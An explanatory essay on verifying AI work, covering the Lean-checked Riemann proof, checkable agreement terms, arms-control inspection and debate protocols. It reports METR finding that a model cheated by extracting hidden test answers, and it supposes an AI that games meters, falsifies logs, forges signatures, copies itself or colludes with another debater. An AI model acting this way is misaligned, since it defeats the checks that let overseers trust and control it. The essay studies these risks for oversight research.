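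The wording needed its own check because the kernel cannot check whether a theorem deserves its name. A file could define the Riemann zeta function wrongly, prove something trivial about it and label the result "Riemann hypothesis", and the kernel would accept it. In this case, other people had fixed the wording in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib 20 months before the proof appeared. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll also used the same definitions to prove a classical theorem of Dirichlet about prime numbers, which would probably have been impossible if the definitions had been badly wrong.

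Two independent tools then compared Alpöge's theorems with the intended statements. All five of his main theorems matched, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. People therefore had to understand only one line and the definitions behind it, and computers dealt with the other 17 million lines.

The checkers also guarded against tampering. Lean files can contain programs that run while the files are being processed, and a malicious one could interfere with the check. So the checkers exported the proof as data containing no runnable code and tested the export. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of people independently built the library and obtained the same proof file. This made it unlikely that a faulty or corrupted machine had produced the file.

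The remaining risk is a bug in the kernel, and Lean has had some. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, expecting that different versions are unlikely to share a bug. Several of these checkers accepted the proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. These guarantees still rest on assumptions, since Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Not every check had finished when the organisations issued their certificate. According to a log kept by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, the official kernel was still replaying the full export on 22 November, although the separate builds of all 175,187 modules had succeeded.

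This is strong evidence for completeness but weaker evidence for soundness. As far as anyone knows, the theorem was true and nobody was trying to cheat, so the checkers weren't tested against a capable system trying to get a false theorem accepted. Checkers written by different programmers may not share accidental bugs, but a hostile prover could search for a single false proof that exploits a different bug in each one. The formally verified checkers are a better defence, because the prover would have to find a flaw in the assumptions behind the verification.

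### A proof that nobody fully understands

James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was excited that the problem had been solved but found how it was solved "slightly unsatisfying". International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof. That includes Alpöge, who steered the project towards a promising approach, after which Claude made advances beyond his command of the subject. Alpöge said that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and he expects other mathematicians to simplify the argument enormously.

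The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules predate AI. They require proper publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among experts, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη έλυσε μαθηματικό πρόβλημα*. By December no journal had published a human-readable account of the proof.

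A certified proof may be enough for someone who only wants to check that a prover did what it promised. If an AI system agreed to deliver software that never opens two particular valves at once, a city with a certified proof of that property could install the software without following any of the proof's steps. But the city still wouldn't know how the system had done it, and so wouldn't know what else the system could do. Mathematicians are in that position now, because they know that the hypothesis is true, but until they understand the method, they can only guess which other problems it will solve.

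People had also badly misjudged when a proof would come. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected one around 2035, and as recently as July their estimate had been in the 2040s. Anyone whose safety depends on an AI system being unable to find something has to make this kind of forecast.

### Results that arrive without a formal proof

OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

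Human specialists have to check those manuscripts by reading them. If each takes 40 hours, a hundred would occupy one specialist for two working years. A careful reader can miss errors that a kernel would catch at once, and a model's fluent writing may make them harder to notice. For example, OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems, appeared in September, two months before the Riemann proof, but UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* reports that people have not yet verified it with the same confidence.

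Researchers have begun to treat a Lean proof as a condition of publishing. Computational Complexity noted in September that the mathematician Buckmaster had held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. AGMAI, an advisory panel that OpenAI created, has recommended that AI companies release formal proofs with their results, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

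The same policy would suit the weaker party to an agreement. How easy a result is to check depends partly on the form in which the prover delivers it, and the prover is best placed to do the extra work. Humans can refuse to credit any claim that comes without a proof their own checker accepts, rather than accept 722 manuscripts and hope to find the bad ones. They would lose some true results that the prover couldn't formalise, and the policy only works for claims that someone can state as a theorem, which excludes most terms of an agreement.

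### The refuted hypothesis about 3-SAT

OpenAI's biggest claim in computer science came with a formal proof from the start, and it shows how much work can remain for people even then. According to the exponential time hypothesis, there is a positive constant *c* such that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the puzzle of switches and conditions, takes at least 2 to the power *cn* steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of switches. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) mentions a method from 1985 whose running time grows as about 1.618ⁿ. For 100 switches, that is roughly 8 × 10²⁰ steps, compared with 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible settings. The hypothesis allows such improvements, but only up to a limit. Refuting it requires showing that for every positive *c*, however small, some algorithm takes fewer than 2 to the power *cn* steps on all large enough puzzles.

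OpenAI says that its system found such an algorithm on 16 October and that Lean verified the proof the next day. It announced the result on 26 October. The algorithm counts a puzzle's solutions exactly, which also settles whether there are any, and it needs only a polynomial amount of memory. Anthropic published a separate refutation, and Shiva Kintali posted a simplified version of OpenAI's proof within a day of its announcement.

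Lean verified a slightly weaker result than the one in OpenAI's manuscript. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) compared the two. The manuscript's exponent grows as *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), and the Lean theorem has (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*. Either result refutes the hypothesis, but the exponents can differ greatly for puzzles of a given size. With the hidden constants set to one and logarithms to base 2, the manuscript's exponent drops below *n*, the exponent for trying every setting, once there are more than 65,536 switches. The verified exponent drops below *n* for good only beyond 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ switches, a number with almost 20,000 digits. Someone who knew only that "Lean verified the result" could easily think it had verified the stronger claim.

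People also have to check what the formal statement means. For the Riemann hypothesis, outsiders had written the statement long before the proof. OpenAI published its own statement together with its proof, so reviewers have to confirm that it defines a puzzle, a machine and a step of computation in the ordinary way. If the definitions allowed a machine to multiply and divide numbers of any length in a single step, that machine could solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and the kernel would still accept a correct proof about it. OpenAI's formalisation uses the standard model, a machine that works on a tape, but reviewers still have to confirm the details.

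Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis, are leading an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. They wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification, and they asked OpenAI for all its raw data, which it agreed to publish. They are unpaid and may publish whatever they conclude, according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*. Still, OpenAI arranged for named experts to examine its claim. The AGMAI panel had advised against that practice the day before, partly because a company can borrow the reputation of the people it selects. A prover gains an advantage by choosing its verifier, even when, as here, the people it chose have good reason to look hard.

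Cook declared the hypothesis false one day after the announcement, but Guan and colleagues still describe both refutations as under review.

### What would happen if finding became easy

Suppose the trend continued and someone found a fast, practical way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Even a proof that P = NP might not provide such a method, because a polynomial-time algorithm can still be far too slow to use. After the Riemann proof, the chance on prediction markets that someone will settle P versus NP before 2028 rose in a week from 5% to above 50%. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction. If Aaronson's 96% estimate is about right, an answer would most likely confirm that some solutions are hard to find. The extreme case is still useful because it separates the safeguards that need finding to be hard from those that don't.

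If Lean's rules are consistent, no Lean proof of a false theorem exists, so even a prover with unlimited search power can't find one. Statistical soundness holds against such a prover for a similar reason, because the false messages that would get past the verifier depend on random choices it hasn't made yet. Digital signatures are different, because a forged signature is a string of symbols that exists and would pass a public test. People rely on that string being too hard to find.

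Commitments have the same weakness. Suppose the AI system that runs a city's water supply must publish a hash of its treatment log every midnight and hand over the log whenever an auditor asks. Because a hash is much shorter than the log, many possible logs have the same hash. The scheme works because nobody knows how to find two such logs. If the system could find an honest log and a flattering one with the same hash, it could publish that hash and decide later which log to show.

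Signatures would fail in the same city. The water meters might sign their readings and send them over a network that the system controls, but a system that could forge signatures could replace any reading. Computationally sound proofs, such as the SNARGs that blockchains use, would also stop being evidence. Zero-knowledge proofs of the kind that Goldreich and colleagues designed would remain sound, but a verifier that could break the encryption would learn the secrets they were meant to hide.

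The city could repair its meters without any assumption about what is hard to find. For each reading, the meter and the city share two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*, both smaller than a large prime *p*. The meter sends its reading *m* together with a tag,

*t* = *am* + *b*,

where both sides keep only the remainder after division by *p*. To pass off a different reading *m′*, the system would need the tag *t* + *a*(*m′* − *m*), so it would have to know *a*. Seeing *m* and *t* doesn't help, because every possible *a* fits them with exactly one *b*. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, its chance of guessing right is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, however clever it is. The meter must use each pair of numbers only once. At one reading a minute, a year's supply takes up about 8.4 megabytes, which a technician could load by hand.

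Most other cryptographic safeguards are harder to replace, so the results that followed the refutation matter. Many signature schemes rely on elliptic curves. Anyone can quickly add a point on such a curve to itself *k* times, but recovering *k* from the result, the discrete logarithm problem, takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on a typical curve with the best established methods. kjfriedo reported in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* that the October preprint, which gives a much faster algorithm for ordinary computers, came from researchers in Bochum, including Akshima and Eike Kiltz. The algorithm's speed is again a claim about how the running time grows, and the result depends on refutations that are still under review. A 24 November paper on the same kind of algorithm prompted the engineer 菅野 (Satoru Kanno) to ask in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* whether ECDSA,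 a widely used signature scheme, was really broken.

*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) already builds on the October preprints to attack a family of problems behind newer encryption. It lists ChatGPT as its author, "with a lot of prompting from Nigel Paul Smart". It disclaims any practical attack and has not been peer reviewed. If the reviewers found a serious flaw in the 3-SAT algorithm, the attacks that depend on it would no longer be supported.

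The quantum algorithm that Anthropic's models found in November is slower than existing methods at the key sizes people actually use. Anthropic's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), still recommends hybrid systems, which combine several cryptographic methods so that an attacker has to break all of them, and systems whose operators can switch methods quickly. Humans who check a more capable party could follow the same advice wherever they can't avoid cryptography. They would still rely on that party being unable to find some attacks, but it would need more than one discovery to defeat them.

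So the weaker party's leverage depends on easy, sound checking and doesn't require finding to stay hard. Easy finding could still hurt the weaker party, for instance by helping the stronger party discover more profitable breaches. That would raise *g*, the gain from breaking the agreement. The remedy would be a larger penalty, since better checking can't raise the chance of detection above one.

### People who only check

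Impagliazzo would have preferred a person to find the refutation and explain how they had thought of it, and he worried that AI models could reduce people to verifying what the models discover. The argument about agreements gives humans this same role. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports his concern and also quotes more cheerful colleagues. Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, felt vindicated, and Paturi expected human creativity to keep guiding research.

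The worry concerns not only mathematicians' working lives but also whether people can keep checking well. The kernel does the tedious part, but someone has to write the statement and recognise a bad definition. Loeffler and Stoll could do this for the Riemann hypothesis because they knew the subject well from years of proving things. If people stop finding proofs, fewer of them may acquire the knowledge needed to say what a proof should establish. They could ask an AI system to write the statements, but then the prover would also be writing the statements its proofs are checked against.

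Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, drew a different lesson from the Riemann proof. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he predicted that the methods behind it would generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". A reliable automatic test lets a developer train a model on millions of attempts and reward those that pass, without paying a person to judge each one. Easy checking would then help make the stronger party even stronger. Yudkowsky counted "make AI better at making AI" among the things one can test, and if he is right about that, the capability gap could widen quickly.

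One proof is weak evidence for so broad a prediction. Tests of AI research are also much worse than Lean. It may take weeks of computing to tell whether a new training method works, and a model can raise its benchmark score without becoming more useful. But the prediction could affect an agreement even if it holds only in some areas. If AI systems improve fastest where tests are good, they will become very good at meeting the terms that humans can check, while their conduct on everything else improves more slowly or not at all.

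## Which terms of an agreement can be checked at all?

Whether humans can check a term of an agreement depends mostly on its logical form. How hard the term is to keep matters much less. Suppose the AI system that runs a city's water supply makes three promises:

- It will deliver a pump schedule that uses less than 40 megawatt-hours a day and keeps every tank at least half full.
- It will never copy itself to a machine outside the waterworks.
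- It will act in the city's interest.

The city needs only the pump schedule itself to check whether the system has met this term. It can run the stated test on whatever the system delivers, and a missing or faulty schedule is as easy to recognise as a good one. This holds even if no human engineer could have found the schedule.

The promise about copying covers every outside machine at every moment. The city could prove a breach by finding one copy, but to prove compliance it would have to rule out copies on all those machines at all times, which it can't do. Even if it searched a thousand machines and found nothing, there could still be a copy on another.

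The promise to act in the city's interest has no formal specification, meaning no statement of its requirements precise enough for a machine to test. Two engineers with all the facts could still disagree about whether cheaper water or larger drought reserves would serve the city better, because they interpret the promise differently.

The wording of a term can hide what kind of claim it is. "Deliver the cheapest pump schedule" means that no possible schedule costs less, which is a claim about every schedule, even though it reads like a promise with a certificate.

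### What it takes to prove that nothing better exists

A term like "cheapest" can take a lot of computation to check, because it requires proof that no other option is cheaper. After Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden, proving that no tour was shorter took fourteen more months and about 85 years of processor time, according to the University of Waterloo's *Sweden Computation Log*.

A proof of this kind doesn't have to try every tour. Suppose there are five towns, A to E. The distances are 3 from A to B, 4 from B to C, 5 from C to D, 4 from D to E and 6 from E back to A, and every other pair of towns is at least 7 apart. Going round in alphabetical order gives a tour of length 22. Every tour uses two links at each town. The two shortest links add up to 9 at A, 7 at B, 9 at C, 9 at D and 10 at E, which makes 44. Adding up a tour's links town by town counts each link twice, so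 twice the length of any tour is at least 44, and no tour can be shorter than 22.

For Sweden, this simple bound is lower than the length of the best tour, so the researchers needed a stronger one. According to the University of Waterloo, they let a computer use fractions of links, such as half a link, subject to rules that every real tour obeys. The shortest fractional solution can't be longer than the shortest tour, and its length gets closer to that of the shortest tour as the rules get stricter. The first attempt proved that no tour was shorter than about 855,391 units, 206 below the length of Helsgaun's tour. To close the gap, the researchers split the tours into groups, such as those that use a particular link and those that don't, found a bound for each group, and kept splitting. The fifth and last of these searches produced a tree of 167,263 groups and ended in January 2004. The researchers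 then spent until May checking the 14.8 million rules they had relied on.

Raising the lower bound on the tour's length the last two units, from 855,595 to 855,597, took about eight years of processor time, according to the University of Waterloo's *Finding the Sweden Tour*. Yet by June 2003 the researchers had proved that no tour could beat Helsgaun's by more than 0.01%. A city could similarly ask for a pump schedule with a proof that no other is more than 0.01% cheaper. It would lose almost nothing by not requiring proof that the schedule is the cheapest possible, and it might get its proof a year earlier. Eurasia Review recommends that buyers of routing software ask for such a checkable bound.

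The prover can also do most of the work of making such a proof easy to check. In *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) packed the proof for an even larger tour into a 32.2-megabyte file. The original computation had taken more than 136 years of processor time. A 6,646-line program checked the file in 569 hours, roughly one two-thousandth of that. The program spent all but 26 minutes of the check on 826 rules that matched no known pattern and had no stored proof. Storing more proofs in the file would have shortened the check but made the file much longer.

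Such proofs now take less computing time. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that Helsgaun found the best tour of 81,998 South Korean bars within about a day in December 2024. The proof that no tour was better followed two months later, after about 44 years of processor time. That is half of what the proof for Sweden took, for more than three times as many stops, although the machines were newer and the researchers wondered whether they had been lucky.

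All these proofs are about a fixed table of distances that both sides can read. No file could prove in the same way that a system has never copied itself, because nobody has a table of everything that has happened in the world.

### The dispute over whether checking is easier in general

Researchers who hope to delegate work to AI have argued for years about how much of that work resembles the pump schedule. In a 2022 essay published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, Yudkowsky argued that no plan simple enough for humans to check would be powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI. He expected people to fail because they would have to succeed on the first critical try. He did not claim that making AI safe would be impossible with 100 years and unlimited retries.

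Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that in almost every field of research, verifying good work is much easier than producing it. He said that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea, and someone who could never build a graphics chip can run programs on it to see whether it works. Critics pointed to Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians generally accepted for eleven years before anyone refuted it. They also doubted that non-experts know what to check. For example, someone who hires a programmer can see that the program runs, but may not think to ask whether anyone else could modify it later.

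John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, offered a counterexample from computing. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no procedure can tell for every possible program whether it halts. Wentworth also objected to using P ≠ NP to support the general claim that checking is easier than finding, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

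His point about NP is right, but the halting example compares two different tasks. The writer can choose a program that clearly halts, while the checker must handle any program it is given. If both had to answer the same question about the same program, checking could never be harder than finding, because the checker could ignore the evidence and work out the answer itself.

Christiano also argued that the checker can reject work that is too hard to check. For example, a buyer who needs a program that halts can refuse one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and halts only if it finds one. The buyer might instead require every loop to have a fixed limit, which makes it easy to see that the program halts. This rule excludes some programs that do halt, but an honest supplier can easily follow it. The city can likewise refuse a pump schedule and ask for one that is easier to check.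 It can't do this with the promise about copying, because that promise concerns the past year's events, which can't be replaced.

Wentworth replied that checking becomes hard when the checker must rule out every possible problem, especially if someone is trying to hide one. He argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If missing an error were punished by death, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. He added that a correct report of a security hole, like the bug reports in Leike's talk, is easy to check, though flaws that a capable party plants on purpose may be a harder case.

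Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, wrote that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find faults he would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have no reason to fix these faults because buyers don't know what to look for. This is evidence against the claim that checking is easy, but Christiano claimed only that checking is easier than doing the work. Choosing a refrigerator is still far easier than building one, even for a buyer who overlooks its faults.

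In the discussion below the essay, Wentworth wrote that he could not state a formal test for which refrigerator was best for him by his own long-term values. A commenter replied that nobody can describe any computation that would solve this problem, however slowly, so it isn't a hard problem in the sense of complexity theory. For the same reason, faster computers and cleverer proofs don't help with "act in the city's interest", because they reduce the computation a test needs and this promise has no test.

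Even a term that sounds precise can be hard to check when several parties affect the outcome. In another of Wentworth's examples, a hundred workers each make one part of a product, and the product fails. Finding out who made the bad part could be a large project in itself, so the worker responsible for one connector may never learn whether that part caused the failure. Similarly, suppose an AI system treats a city's water, a contractor maintains the pipes, and the water makes people ill. Everyone could see the harm, but the city might be unable to show that the system had broken its promise.

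For an agreement, whether humans can choose the terms matters more than who is right about work in general. If they can, Christiano's advice is sound, and they should refuse any term they can't check. But they may need a term they can't check. Wentworth argued in a later exchange that a single property is enough to block delegation if people's survival depends on it and nobody can verify it. The examples he suggested include whether a system is strategically deceiving people and whether it builds another AI system.

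A penalty that deters breaches of most terms can fail for a term whose breaches are harder to detect. Suppose an agreement has ten terms, and the stronger system gains 1 unit by breaking any of them but loses 5 if it is caught. If the city detects 90% of breaches of nine of the terms, the system loses 4.5 units on average by breaking one of them, so it keeps them. If the city detects only 10% of breaches of the tenth, the average loss is half a unit, so the system breaks it. A penalty above 10 units would deter that breach too, so Christiano's "meaningful chance" of detection can be enough. But the city has to be able to impose the penalty, and some breaches might leave it unable to.

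### Activity that the verifier never sees

The Swedish proof covers only the places on an agreed list. According to the University of Waterloo's *24,978 Cities in Sweden*, the researchers took the list from an American government database in July 2001. If the database had left out a village, the tour would have missed it, and the proof would still have been correct. Similarly, a party to an agreement could prove that every machine on its list complies and still have another that isn't listed.

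Arms-control negotiators faced this problem in the 1980s. The INF Treaty, which came into force on 1 June 1988, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Neither side could search the whole of the other's territory, so the treaty added a narrower check that inspectors could carry out. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes this arrangement at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city where a plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile. The United States could station up to 30 inspectors there, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter but could not enter the plant.

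The plant still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Its first stage resembled that of the SS-20, and it travelled in a similar canister on a similar railcar. The missiles differed most clearly inside, where the SS-20 had two stages, the second 2.87 metres long, and the SS-25 had three, the second 3.07 metres long. Inspectors could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile and take an image of its contents. Eight times a year, they could also pick a missile at random and look inside its open canister to check that it wasn't an SS-20.

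Eight random checks are much more likely to catch large-scale cheating than a single violation. If the plant shipped 80 canisters a year and one held a banned missile, the inspectors would have a 10% chance of finding it. With ten banned missiles, they would have a 67% chance of finding at least one. If more than 1% of a large batch is bad, 300 random checks will find a bad item at least 95% of the time, even if the batch runs to millions. But they would miss a single bad item in a million 99.97% of the time. Sampling therefore suits terms where harm builds up gradually, such as limits on water quality. It offers little protection where one breach is enough to cause the harm, as it might be if the AI system copied itself.

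The inspected side also has to cooperate. A year after the treaty took effect, the X-ray system for the railcars was still not working. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials still had to approve the technical documents, Soviet engineers had to finish the buildings, the Americans had to ship and test the equipment, and then Soviet officials had to approve the equipment and the operating procedures. A party that wanted to delay inspection could do so at any of these steps without openly refusing.

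Inspectors watching the gate at Votkinsk could never have detected a missile built elsewhere, and their 13 years there had run out long before the dispute that ended the treaty. In that dispute, the United States accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records that the United States cited Russian non-compliance when it withdrew, and that the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019. The Insider reports that the American case relied on test launches that the United States said it had tracked, and that nobody can verify this from unclassified data. Evidence of a breach can be short and still fail to persuade people who cannot examine it, which matters if the weaker party needs other people's help to impose a penalty.

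A data centre could have a similar gate. Its only connection to the outside could run through an optical splitter, which would send a copy of every signal to the inspectors' equipment. The inspectors could then pick some of the outputs at random and have the computations repeated in a sealed room. As at Votkinsk, this would cover only the sites they knew about. An AI model is also easier to move secretly than a missile, which needs a factory and a railcar, because a copy of the model is a file that someone could carry out on a drive in their pocket. Running the model takes specialised chips, which are easier to count than files, so an inspectable agreement would probably set terms about chips. The agreement would offer less protection if models came to need fewer chips.

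### Passing the test without serving its purpose

Suppose the city owns every chlorine meter, guards them well and has a complete list of them. The AI system could still inject chlorine just upstream of each meter and leave the water elsewhere untreated. Every reading would be accurate and within the limits. The city wanted safe water at the tap, but the agreement required only acceptable readings at the meters, so the system would have complied with it.

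METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, ran into a similar difficulty in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as any attempt to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model added code to its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

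The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* converts the highest figure to nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. METR introduced the current version of its test in January, and only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

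The three estimates differ because the test was a proxy for what METR wanted to know, which was whether the model could do the work. A successful cheat shows only that the model can get a passing score. An agreement to deliver software that passes a set of hidden tests would have the same problem. A supplier that can read the tests could write a program that gives the expected answers and does nothing else. Even a sound mathematical proof that the program passed would be of no use to the customer.

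The cheating METR reported was visible, but METR warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, because the model might have learned to evade detection. If the number of detected breaches falls, a verifier cannot tell from that number alone whether the system is keeping its promises more often or hiding its breaches better. METR also depended on OpenAI for access to the model and for confidential information. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on that information, although METR reports that the company's review did not change any. METR asked readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

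Humans can make a test better at measuring what they care about. The city could sample water from randomly chosen taps that the system can't predict, instead of relying on fixed meters. That would defeat the trick with the chlorine, but it would still miss a contaminant that nobody had thought to test for. Wentworth observed that stating formally what a program should do is often as much work as writing it. A more capable AI system can write the program, but if humans also let it write the specification, it chooses the test that its own program must pass.

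### Who pays for the checking

The people who made the claim did nearly all of the work for the proof about 85,900 points. At Votkinsk, both sides carried a burden. The United States had to house inspectors for years beside a factory in the Urals, and the Soviet Union had to let them watch its gates. The weaker party gains most from terms that put the burden on the prover, because the prover can usually bear it more easily.

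| Type of term | Evidence if the term is kept | Evidence if it is broken | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver something that passes a stated test | The thing itself | A missing or failed delivery | The prover searches for it; the verifier writes and runs the test |
| A program or plan never breaks a stated rule | A formal proof, sometimes very long | One case that breaks the rule | Mostly the prover, who has to find the proof |
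| Every reading stays within limits | A complete record from meters the verifier controls | One bad reading | The verifier, who has to own and guard the meters |
| Nothing banned leaves a declared site | Records from the gate and random openings, which leave some doubt | One banned item | Both: the verifier supplies inspectors, and the prover gives up some secrecy |
| Never do this anywhere | None that covers everywhere | One instance, if anyone finds it | The verifier, with no limit on how much searching is enough |
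| Act in our interest | None that settles the matter | Harm, often with room to argue about its cause and meaning | Humans, who have to judge each case or write more precise terms |

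## Can checking work when the answer depends on human judgement?

When a machine can't test whether a term of an agreement was kept, a person has to judge each case, which takes a long time when there are many. Suppose the AI system that runs a city's water supply also answers customers' complaints, and has promised that at least 90% of its replies will be fair. A panel of residents can judge whether a reply was fair by reading it and the complaint. At ten minutes each, a million complaints a year would take the panel about 167,000 hours. The city wants the system to prove that it kept its promise while the panel reads only a few dozen complaints and replies.

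Complexity theorists would treat the panel as an oracle, a source that anyone can consult without seeing how it produces its answers. A company's database or the web can be an oracle too. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract that is correct only if a human expert would approve every passage.

### Why the classical proofs fail

Sum-check can count things, but it can't reliably count fair replies when a panel has to judge them. Twenty switches have about a million settings, so each complaint could have its own. But in the last step of sum-check, the verifier evaluates a formula at numbers that no real switch can take, such as the 5, 3 and 6 in the small example. The panel has no formula and can only judge actual complaints. No complaint corresponds to a switch set to 5, so the verifier can't carry out the one step that exposes a lie.

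A proof method relativizes if its guarantees hold no matter which oracle, or black box, the computation consults. The proof that IP = PSPACE does not relativize. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the theorem itself is false once computations can consult an oracle, and so is the PCP theorem. According to Guan and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute holds that an interactive proof is relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes. That requirement is too strong for terms like the pump schedule, which a machine can test without asking anyone, but it is right for a promise about fairness.

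No method with a single prover can relativize for every computation, meaning that none can always keep working when the computation consults an oracle, such as a panel of human judges. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved this, and Chen and colleagues explain the idea behind the proof. Suppose an AI system promised that all of its million replies would be fair. A single unfair reply would break the promise, so a verifier that can't predict the panel's verdicts would have to ask the panel about every reply. Researchers have responded by adding a second AI system or by restricting the kinds of computation and oracle they allow.

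### How debate narrows a dispute

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, who picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks two systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each looks for the best objection to the last statement rather than listing everything relevant about the two places, so the debate follows a single line through an enormous tree of possible arguments.

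Irving and colleagues use a dispute about counting prime numbers to show why one line can be enough. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes among the numbers from 0 to 63, when there are really 18. At each step she has to split the range in half and state a count for each half, and Bob picks the half he disputes:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Bob disputes |
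|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 18 | 11 and 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 7 | 4 and 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 3 | 2 and 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 48–49 |
| 48–49 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 49 |

Alice's counts for the two halves of a range always add up to her count for the whole range, so if her count for the range is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob can point to it. After six steps she has to defend the claim that 49 is prime, and the judge only needs to notice that 49 is 7 × 7.

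The judge did some addition and ran one test at the end. If the test is "was this reply fair?", the same procedure can settle in twenty steps how many of a million replies were fair, and the panel reads only one complaint. The method works with any oracle because the last question is always about a real complaint. But it needs Bob to choose which half to examine at each step. If Alice had lied about only one complaint and the panel picked halves at random, it would reach that complaint about once in a million tries.

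Irving and colleagues also proved that a polynomial-time judge can answer every question in PSPACE through debate, given polynomially many turns and perfect play on both sides. The same judge can answer the questions in P when working alone, and those in NP when checking evidence from a single AI system. A single prover can also extend the judge's reach to PSPACE for ordinary computations, but Chen and colleagues note that only the debate result relativizes.

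### What debate takes for granted

Chen and colleagues list three assumptions they think may be unrealistic: the two AI systems have the right incentives, they are equally capable, and one of them is truthful. In the counting dispute, Alice would have got away with claiming 19 if Bob had agreed.

Irving and colleagues hoped the rules would produce a truthful debater. One side wins only if the other loses, so Bob gains by exposing Alice's lies. Their central claim was that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they said only experiments could show whether this was true in a given setting. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that the 2018 paper did not formally analyse the game it proposed. The incentive to be truthful can also fail if the judge already believes something false and won't change their mind, because both debaters then do best by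 agreeing with the judge.

If Alice is much more capable than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he can't refute. A laboratory can avoid this by training two copies of the same model against each other. A city that deals with an independent AI system would have to find an equally capable second system and make sure the two didn't cooperate. Systems that expected to deal with each other for decades might gain more by covering for each other than by winning debates in front of a human panel.

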